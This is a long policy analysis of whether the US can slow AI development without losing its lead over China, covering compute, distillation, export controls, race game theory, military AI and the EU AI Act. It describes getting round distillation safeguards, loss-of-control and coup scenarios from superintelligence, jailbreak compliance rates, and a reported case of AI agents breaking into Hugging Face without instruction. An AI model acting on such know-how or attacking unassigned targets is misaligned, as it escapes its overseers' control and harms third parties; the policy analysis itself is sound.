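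None of these numbers directly measures what a legislator wants to know. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training material, espionage and the use of American models in research. An American slowdown would not affect the homegrown part but could shrink much of the rest.

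### What compute is worth in months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the US a lead of about 13 months. IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lead.

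These figures imply a rate of exchange between compute and time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. If American developers lose a share x of their compute, the time they lose is

3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − x)) months.

Losing 1 per cent of its compute sets a developer back about a day and a half. Losing 10 per cent sets it back about two weeks, and losing half sets it back 3.25 months. Small losses cause only short delays because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.

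Alexander instead assumes in his Astral Codex Ten post that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling.

| Compute lost | At 3.25 months per doubling | Tenfold worth one year | Tenfold worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 17 days | 33 days |
| 50% | 3.25 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |

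The choice of assumption hardly matters for light rules, since Alexander's 2 per cent rise in training costs amounts to a delay of three to six days. It matters a lot for heavy rules, because at his upper figure losing half its compute would erase the entire measured US lead. But if compute made that much difference, a tenfold shortage should have left China two years behind. Something else would then have to be making up well over a year of the difference, and most of the candidates come from the US.

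These losses also happen only once. A laboratory that permanently gives up 10 per cent of its compute stays two weeks behind its old schedule, so long as the rest keeps growing as before. Under a fixed ceiling on compute, by contrast, every doubling of Chinese compute would take another 3.25 months off the advantage, and four doublings would remove it.

The estimate that distillation recovered 6.5 months depends on IFP's compute ratio of 16, which is open to question. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that gave the US 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of only 5.3. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio would put China 7.8 months behind. Compute alone would then explain China's whole lag, leaving almost nothing for distillation to have recovered. IFP's ratio is probably the better guide to who can train the strongest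 model, because it covers what the top laboratories can use, while the Federal Reserve's figures cover whole countries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also shows a very wide gap between individual companies, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### How a follower drafts

American developers at the frontier have no better model to copy, and they have used up most of the text on the internet. They now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts a task, such as a hard maths problem, and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times, reinforcement learning takes more than half of American companies' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

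A follower can skip much of the search by training on an American model's output. It sends the model many tasks, usually through accounts that hide who is asking, and records the answers and any visible reasoning and actions. It then trains its own model to reproduce them, and can run reinforcement learning from that higher starting point. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But the small model was learning from a much stronger one, and a company needs far more data to approach the frontier. Chinese companies appear to be collecting it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five of them had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, in a campaign aimed at software engineering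 and other long tasks.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for all the ways a follower gains from staying close behind a leader. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and needs much less effort to hold the same speed. Distillation is one form of drafting. A follower also learns which efficiency methods work without running the experiments that failed. It can buy specialised datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning a few months after the leaders did, when they are much cheaper. A laboratory that waits until this material costs a tenth as much gets the same result as an otherwise identical laboratory that bought earlier, and can spend the savings on something else. Followers also gain from published research, gossip and theft. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months.

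Slowing a leader can also slow its followers, as Arbel and Tokson argued, because the followers are drafting behind it. If an American laboratory reached some level of capability today, then by IFP's figures China would match it in 6.5 months by copying, or in 13 months on its own. If the laboratory got there three months late, the copy would be three months late too, and the lead would still be 6.5 months. The lead would shrink only if the American delay exceeded 6.5 months, because China would then get there sooner on its own than by copying. The table compares this with the race argument, which assumes a fixed Chinese schedule.

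| American delay | Lead if China copies until it can get there alone | Lead if China keeps its present schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | None |
| 10 months | 3 months | China leads by 3.5 months |
| 13 months | None | China leads by 6.5 months |

Chinese laboratories both copy and do original work, and they keep what they have learned, so the real outcome would fall somewhere between the two columns. The table still shows that the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on the source of China's progress. A three-month slowdown would use up nearly half the lead in one case and none of it in the other. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead could permit a slowdown of anywhere from six months to a year.

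How much China gains from distillation is disputed. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without it, which is close to IFP's estimate. ChinaTalk mentions other estimates in the same area but says they vary widely. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before adding restrictions. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. If the sceptics are right, the last column of the table is more realistic, and the race argument is stronger than ChinaTalk allows.

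### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The first restricts what American companies can put into development, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would use up "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it.

At this exchange rate, if American laboratories gave up half their compute, their underlying advantage would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months for China, the lead would be 3.25 months. If it instead recovered half of the remaining advantage, the lead would be 4.9 months. If the laboratories gave up three-quarters of their compute, the lead would be zero under the first assumption and 3.25 months under the second. A cut of a tenth would be hard to notice under either assumption.

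This calculation assumes that China's compute doesn't change. If a limit left American chips idle, their owners would look for other customers, and some of those would be Chinese companies that rent compute abroad. A limit on American training therefore needs export controls too, or Chinese companies will end up using part of the compute that American companies give up.

The calculation also can't estimate the effect of a ban on automated research, because IFP based it on how compute related to capability when people still did most of the research. If AI systems soon do most of it, a laboratory barred from using them would lose far more ground than one with 10 per cent fewer chips.

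### Holding models back before release

In the second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. This isn't pacing, because capability keeps growing inside the laboratories, but ChinaTalk considers it because American regulation seems to be moving in this direction.

Its reasoning is that Chinese developers can't distil models they can't access. If drafting gains Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delay releasing their models by an extra six, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new material. The gap between the best American and Chinese models may hardly change, and could even widen in America's favour.

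Chinese developers are now about seven months behind the American models on sale. The real gap, measured against the best models that exist, is about nine months, because ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased models. Suppose American companies waited another six months before each release. If Chinese progress didn't depend on those releases at all, the real gap would stay at nine months, and the gap customers see would shrink to one month. If it depended on them heavily, the real gap would grow towards the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk expects if Chinese developers couldn't draw on American releases, and customers would see a gap of five or six months.

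In both cases the Chinese models on sale would look closer to the American ones than they do now, even though the US had lost no ground in capability or had gained some. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose revenue, though it doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Long testing periods also make good security more important, because a model that stays in the laboratory for eight months is a better target for thieves, who could get it early only by stealing it.

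Restrictions on inputs would probably slow dangerous models from abroad too. MTS Live's *America First* argues that Kimi K3's developers borrowed something from American models, and that tools for pacing American development would therefore probably slow open models elsewhere. If so, the leakage argument is weaker than it looks, because much of what might leak in from abroad starts out in American laboratories. The article also credits Chinese researchers with several techniques that American laboratories have since adopted.

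### Chips, people and original research

China won't always be short of compute. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap in processing power and data transfer speed, though major bottlenecks remained. How much of the American lead a slowdown would use up therefore depends on when it happens and how long it lasts. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the US comes out ahead if AI starts to improve itself rapidly within a few years, because the US has the chips. The forecasters agree that China will be in a strong position if that happens only in the 2030s. A delay of a few months while the ratio is near 16 would use up much less of the lead than a delay of several years while the ratio falls.

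In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's other strengths, such as its engineers, electricity and data, would matter little during a slowdown, although people who fear one often point to them. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and their researchers have less compute for testing ideas. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power helps little without chips to run on it.

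Qian writes that American and Chinese laboratories train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet data. The gains now come from later stages of training, which use specialised material that Chinese companies still buy. Qian's case is persuasive for a slowdown of months, but less so for one of several years, in which more researchers could move and Chinese suppliers could catch up.

Chinese laboratories might also find better methods of their own, as they have before. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes them as the world leaders in research on making models more efficient. ChinaTalk is not convinced that scarcity forces them to be inventive, and cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason for laboratories with less compute to discover improvements faster. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American laboratories,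 especially when published, so they don't necessarily shorten the American lead.

An American slowdown might, however, push followers into more original work. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap but make it hard to take the lead. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. With fewer new American models to copy, more companies might stop distilling. They would probably fall further behind at first, since copying is faster, but a long slowdown might leave the US facing stronger competitors.

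### What safeguards can't hide

American laboratories want to end distillation, so Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts at extraction. According to ChinaTalk, these measures can't stop all of it. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the model edits files and runs tests on the developer's own computer, where its actions are visible. A Chinese laboratory can collect the code and the sequence of actions, run the tests to see which attempts succeeded, and train on those before continuing with its own reinforcement learning. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions.

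China seems to have copied US models most in programming, where it is also closest to the US. In a case of copying that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and concentrated on programming by AI agents. Programming is also one of the more dangerous abilities to copy, because it helps with breaking into computer systems and building the next generation of AI.

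Better safeguards against distillation would change the effect of a slowdown. If they worked perfectly, and distillation were the only form of drafting, the lead would grow to about 13 months. But Chinese developers would then be advancing on their own, so an American delay would no longer slow them, and each month of delay would shorten the lead by a month. On IFP's figures, a three-month delay would leave the US ten months ahead with safeguards and at most 6.5 months ahead without them. If China could only copy, safeguards would make no difference for a delay of more than 6.5 months, because China would by then be getting there alone anyway. Someone who wants a short slowdown therefore has good reason to want distillation stopped first.

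### When AI does the research

A six-month lead may matter more if AI systems take over AI research, because even a small lead could then compound. A country that paused just before that point could let its rival pass it and stay ahead for good. This is the best reason to doubt reassuring calculations of how much of the lead a slowdown would use up, because every estimate of what a month's lead is worth comes from a period of fairly steady progress.

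Evidence is mixed on whether the acceleration has begun. In its August 2026 report, IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch's independent index showed no recent speed-up. IFP also thinks full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

Even a real acceleration from automated research wouldn't settle the case for racing. A rival with a sixteenth of the compute can run far fewer automated researchers, so its progress should accelerate more slowly. It would also automate its research later if it had been relying on the advances of a leader that had slowed down. A short pause near the threshold of automation might therefore be survivable, but this doesn't make a long one safe. A pause that lasted until Chinese developers had automated their own research would give up the American advantage when it was worth most.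 The danger is greatest if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones at programming, since AI research is largely software work.

### Tighter controls in late 2026

American export controls had a mixed record before the end of 2026. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that officials had repeatedly taken months to close loopholes, but that the controls had still slowed Chinese progress substantially. It explained that good Chinese models kept appearing because controls affect a whole industry more than they affect any single training run. A company that is short of chips can still gather enough for one important model, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

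Renting chips abroad was one way to gather them, and the US Commerce Department restricted it in November. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres has required a licence since 19 November if the computing power is above a threshold roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with exceptions for some American companies.

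The safeguards against distillation had also become much stricter. Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers could harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI said its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning had dropped from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies were assessing their own work, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards. A grey market of Chinese resellers already offers access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

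According to Reuters' unnamed sources, Chinese developers felt the effects within weeks. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of the safeguards. It had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot, which rents computing power for training and prefers foreign providers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses foreign access entirely. Kimi K4 would have been due around January 2027 on the old schedule, but one source now expects it around the middle of that year.

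This is the most direct evidence so far that Chinese progress depends on American models and chips. But it comes from a few anonymous people, and companies miss release dates for many reasons. The developers are also adapting. Moonshot has started to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip-makers about using their processors for training. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, on 23 November and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Safeguards at two companies evidently do little if a third company's models are nearly as useful to distil.

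Anthropic has argued that the US could be 12 to 24 months ahead if it stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its estimate needs checking. The lower figure is close to IFP's calculation that ending distillation alone would give about 13 months. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months, a 24-month lead would take about 170 times China's compute, unless the other forms of drafting are worth a great deal or compute matters as much as Alexander's upper figure implies.

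The measured gap had not yet changed much by the end of November. GLM-5.3 was still only six to seven months behind on Epoch's index, but Z.ai had released it in the summer, before the chip rule. If IFP is right about distillation and the safeguards hold, the next Chinese flagship models should trail by closer to a year.

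## What a country loses by coming second

A safety rule that used up the whole American lead could still be worth adopting if being overtaken did less harm than the rule prevented. The race argument's fourth premise is that being overtaken would do more harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this claim in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Whether he is right depends on what the leading country could do before the other caught up.

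### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for the premise by describing two possible worlds. In the good one, the US has tightened its chip controls, curbed distillation and built a lead of 12 to 24 months. When an American laboratory releases a much stronger model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to secure their networks and set norms for AI. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese army's hackers get further into American infrastructure, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

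Anthropic's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will use AI for repression. These governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, which has limited how much they could repress, and AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. Anthropic also expects that a government with a new model could put it to military use within weeks, and that the countries that build the best systems will shape the rules for everyone else.

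Its best example is its own Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, even by a few months, the Chinese government could have used those flaws in attacks before anyone repaired them.

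In Anthropic's introduction to the bad scenario, Chinese companies catch up with America and even overtake it. In the detailed version, though, Chinese models are still slightly weaker, and the harm comes from China being close behind and adopting AI faster. The gap of six or seven months measured in late 2026 is already much closer to the bad scenario than to the good one. Anyone convinced by the scenario should therefore want a much longer lead. To get one, Anthropic proposes chip controls, action against distillation and exports of American AI, none of which requires weaker safety rules.

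Anthropic lists weaker safety among the harms of a close race, because companies would rush releases and governments would hesitate to regulate. It cites American government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic would profit from the measures it recommends, so its account of the stakes is not neutral. But that account gives little support to the officials who cite such stakes as a reason not to regulate.

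The claim about global standards is harder to judge. When people abroad use a model, its maker's choices affect the answers they get. A model that has passed China's tests for "correct" political answers may give the same answers to a student in Kenya. But the power to set rules also comes from having customers that companies want. The EU has no leading developer, but American companies adapt their products to its laws.

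### Who needs the best model?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman doesn't think the AI race has a finish line. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he compares frontier laboratories to a carmaker that keeps raising its top speed. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 500 miles an hour, but almost everyone else is content with 100. He suspects that fewer and fewer users will need the best model, and he expects AI's effect on the wider economy to depend much more on how people use it at work than on which country reached the frontier first.

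Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity, espionage and military power, where a system's value depends on how it compares with the rival's and "the second best just may not work". He therefore thinks the claim that America can't slow down because of China is partly sincere and partly a convenient excuse for companies and politicians who dislike regulation anyway.

Anthropic accepts that the contest has no finish line. It disagrees with Furman mainly about how many uses need the best model. It expects advanced AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and new materials. If that happens, Furman's comparison to a car that is faster than any commuter needs is a poor one, because a drug company would probably always want a model that is better at research.

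Second place may also be temporary. Arbel and Tokson recall that Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. They accept that a lasting lead could come from chip design, chip-making machines, data centres and power generation. They doubt that self-improving AI would be enough to secure one, because returns usually diminish, hardware and electricity would set limits, and rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

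The last point leaves out what the leader could do in the meantime. Suppose the amount of research that a country's AI systems can do doubles every year. A six-month lead then gives an advantage of about 1.4 to 1. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lead gives an advantage of 64 to 1. The follower still arrives six months later, as Arbel and Tokson expect, but by then the leader might have broken into the follower's military networks, though it probably would not have built many new factories or ships. How much a country loses by coming second therefore depends on how much of a brief software advantage the leader can turn into something lasting.

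### What China is trying to win

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

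Beijing's AI+ programme aims above all to get AI into industry and government, and it prioritises robots. Rules for frontier models would hardly affect a contest over adoption. A factory doesn't need the world's strongest model to inspect welds, and a law that requires testing models for help with biological weapons doesn't stop the factory from installing an inspection system. Privacy, employment and product law would matter far more to how fast Western factories adopt AI.

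Chinese companies don't necessarily share their government's priorities. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete in applications too, but their models are within months of the frontier. The government's priorities can also change. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the American story, and they cite an October 2025 NBC report that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence. China's present aims make it less likely to overtake the US on purpose, but they don't reduce the damage if it does.

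### The Manhattan Trap

Some advocates of racing want the US to build superintelligence through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended such a programme for a lesser goal, artificial general intelligence, or AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the most extreme assumption behind a race to superintelligence and argue that, if it is true, racing defeats its own purpose.

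A government would have a pressing reason for a crash programme to build superintelligence only if two assumptions hold. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage so large that even a rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. The second is that governments know this and care most about their own survival. If both hold, the race becomes dangerous in several ways.

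The race could start a war. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to strike before its rival finishes, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons aimed at data centres and chip factories. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no project for the US to race against. The US would find it hard to hide its own project because of the size of the data centres it needs. China might also not attack because it expected to win, but then it would have to be so close behind that the US had no time to spare for safety. Better security would stop Chinese spies from erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

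The winner could also lose control of its own system. A system that could defeat any foreign army could defeat its owner's army too. It would be decisive only if its capability rose very fast, because with slow progress other countries would keep up. But fast progress leaves the least time to check whether methods of control still work, and a race takes resources away from those checks. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption of decisive power makes a loss of control both more likely and more damaging, though they don't estimate how likely it is.

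Even if the US won the race and kept the system under control, the system would threaten the democracy that the US had raced to protect. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A project run quickly and in secret would also escape most democratic oversight.

Two governments that understood these dangers would both prefer joint restraint to a race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

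10p > 1 + p, that is, when p > 1/9.

On these numbers, a country is justified in holding back if there is at least an 11 per cent chance that the other side will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

### Where the trap fails

The low threshold comes from the assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. If it is worth 9, a country needs to be at least 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. If it is worth more than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and holding back is the worse choice however sure the country is. A government that expects to control superintelligence and remain a democracy will rate victory that highly. The payoffs are not evidence against its view, because they are based on the assumption that victory is dangerous.

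The prediction of war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing too, but they think political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A strike might not end a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". They accept that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, since the US risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments either grasp the stakes fully or don't grasp them at all. A government could easily be worried enough to fund a race but not enough to start a war. The US has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with believing that AI will soon decide who rules the world.

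Nuclear deterrence may also survive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an AI could attack. If they are right, a country that comes second can still defend its existence, which removes both the most frightening consequence of losing the race and the trap's reason for a pre-emptive strike.

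That leaves a wide middle ground, in which the leader gains something valuable but not decisive, such as several years of better hacking abilities. Furman and Anthropic have this kind of advantage in mind, and The Manhattan Trap is a poor argument against seeking it. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the US can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

In one of their examples, the US believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which the US considers as disastrous as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, even though doing so also risks everyone else's.

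Now suppose that a rule would cut the American risk of losing control from 10 to 4 per cent but would create a probability x, previously zero, that China gets there first. The rule lowers the total risk of disaster as long as

0.04(1 − x) + x < 0.10,

which holds when x is below about 6 per cent. If a Chinese victory were only half as bad as losing control, the limit would be about 13 per cent. So even someone who considers defeat as bad as extinction has no reason to refuse every rule. With a lead of six months, a test that delayed the leader by a week or two would probably stay below the limit. A year's pause might not.

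Officials may not make this comparison calmly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that fear of losing could lead governments to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". Schmidt has also made the race argument.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the danger. He wants the US to race so that it can later "cash in" part of its lead, spend the time on alignment and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack first or refuse to be intimidated, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan also needs someone with the authority to slow development at the right moment. A government that treats every lost month as a defeat will never give up part of its lead,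 so his argument still supports regulation, in the form of a rule for slowing down later.

The danger to democracy also counts more heavily against a Chinese win than an American one. Courts, elections and a free press would have some chance of restraining an American project, but almost no chance of restraining a Chinese one. An American could reasonably accept Katzke and Futerman's warning and still want the United States to win, while insisting on close public control of the project.

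### Armed forces and civilian law

Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment comes from a memorandum issued on 9 January by the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026). It requires the armed forces to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the "blockers" to be removed include testing and certification. Contracts must permit "any lawful use", so suppliers can't use their own policies to forbid lawful military applications. Hegseth has since said the department treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

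The American military already uses commercial AI in its operations. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven system (Kane and Chaudhry 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The Pentagon also plans to put xAI's Grok on its classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). In another memorandum, signed in June 2026, Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of Biden's restrictions (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

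Less is public about the other two countries. Anthropic says the Chinese army buys commercial AI and has deployed DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and its claim doesn't show how well the systems would work in a war. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson. Russia has done this without a frontier model of its own, so a lead in frontier AI evidently doesn't guarantee a lead in every kind of weapon.

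Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops it. The Act therefore doesn't stop a European army from fielding autonomous drones against Russia, and it leaves any limits on them to national law and treaties. Because the exemption covers only AI used exclusively for these purposes, a company that sells the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry must still follow the Act for its civilian business.

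Civilian rules can affect armies indirectly because armies now buy general-purpose models that companies build mainly for other customers. The American 30-day deadline runs from a model's public release. If a law delayed that release by five months for testing, soldiers would also get the model five months later, unless the law let developers give the armed forces access during the tests. Such early access would not be new, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already given models to selected customers before releasing them to the public.

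A military exemption works less well for a limit on training compute. If companies can't train a model, the armed forces can't use it, and a government that wanted its own would have to pay for it without civilian sales. The military objection is therefore strong against a long moratorium but weak against testing before release. Rules that protect model weights also help the armed forces, because an enemy could study a stolen copy for weaknesses.

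### Fielding an unreliable weapon early

Hegseth's view of speed is reasonable for some weapons. Let r be the probability that a system works when soldiers use it, B the gain if it works and L the loss if it fails. Using it now is better than leaving it in the laboratory when r × B > (1 − r) × L, or equivalently r > L / (B + L). The ratios in the table are only illustrations.

| Example of a failure | Loss compared with the gain from success | Reliability needed |
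|---|---|---|
| A cheap drone misses its target | Equal | 50% |
| A drone hits friendly troops | 10 times as large | 91% |
| A warning system reports a nuclear attack that isn't happening | 10,000 times as large | 99.99% |

An army can sensibly field a cheap drone that often misses, and it also learns from using the drone. In his memorandum, Hegseth asks for feedback from operators "within days not years". Some faults appear only in combat, so an army that waited for perfect laboratory results might end up with a worse weapon and get it later.

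The calculation is too favourable to AI weapons in one respect, because it treats failures as independent. If 10,000 drones run the same software, they share its weaknesses, and an enemy will look for those weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier models with carefully chosen inputs. A system that worked in 95 per cent of trials could become almost useless once the enemy found the right input. Armies find such weaknesses before the enemy does by attacking their own systems in tests, so skipping tests to save a few months may shorten the weapon's useful life by more than that.

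American oversight of these risks is thin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Testing shows commanders what a system can do and when to stop trusting it, which they need to know to win.

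Imperfect alignment is also a military defect. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. A military system that did the same could strike a country outside the war, and the army that rushed to deploy it would then have another enemy.

Nuclear forces are the clearest case for going slowly whatever a rival does. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues fear that other weak or declining powers may hand launch decisions to AI. If Russia handed them to an unreliable system, the US would gain nothing by copying it, because a second such system would increase the risk of accidental war.

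## Foreign AI systems inside regulated markets

A country can keep its lead in AI and still face danger from models that foreign developers built without its safeguards. The severity of this problem depends on how far the country's rules extend beyond its borders. Western law has some power over a Chinese developer that does business in the West, but very little over the spread of a model file that anyone can copy.

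### How European law applies to a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which includes offering it by direct download under the Act's recitals. A Chinese laboratory that offers its weights to Europeans is therefore a provider even if it has no customers in Europe.

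The Act applies more broadly to finished AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. It covers a foreign company whenever people in the Union use the system's output. A recruiter in Singapore who uses such a program to score candidates for a Dutch bank has to comply.

Before a foreign provider places a model on the market, it must appoint a representative in the Union by written mandate (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Friedl (2025) notes that the EU already used this approach in its data protection and medical device laws. The provider must also document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

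The Act's most important safety duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. These providers must notify the European Commission and manage risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties, but the Commission's *General FAQ* states that they are not exempt from the duties for systemic risk.

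The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and then test a model itself. As a last step, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman mentioned recalls "in extreme cases".

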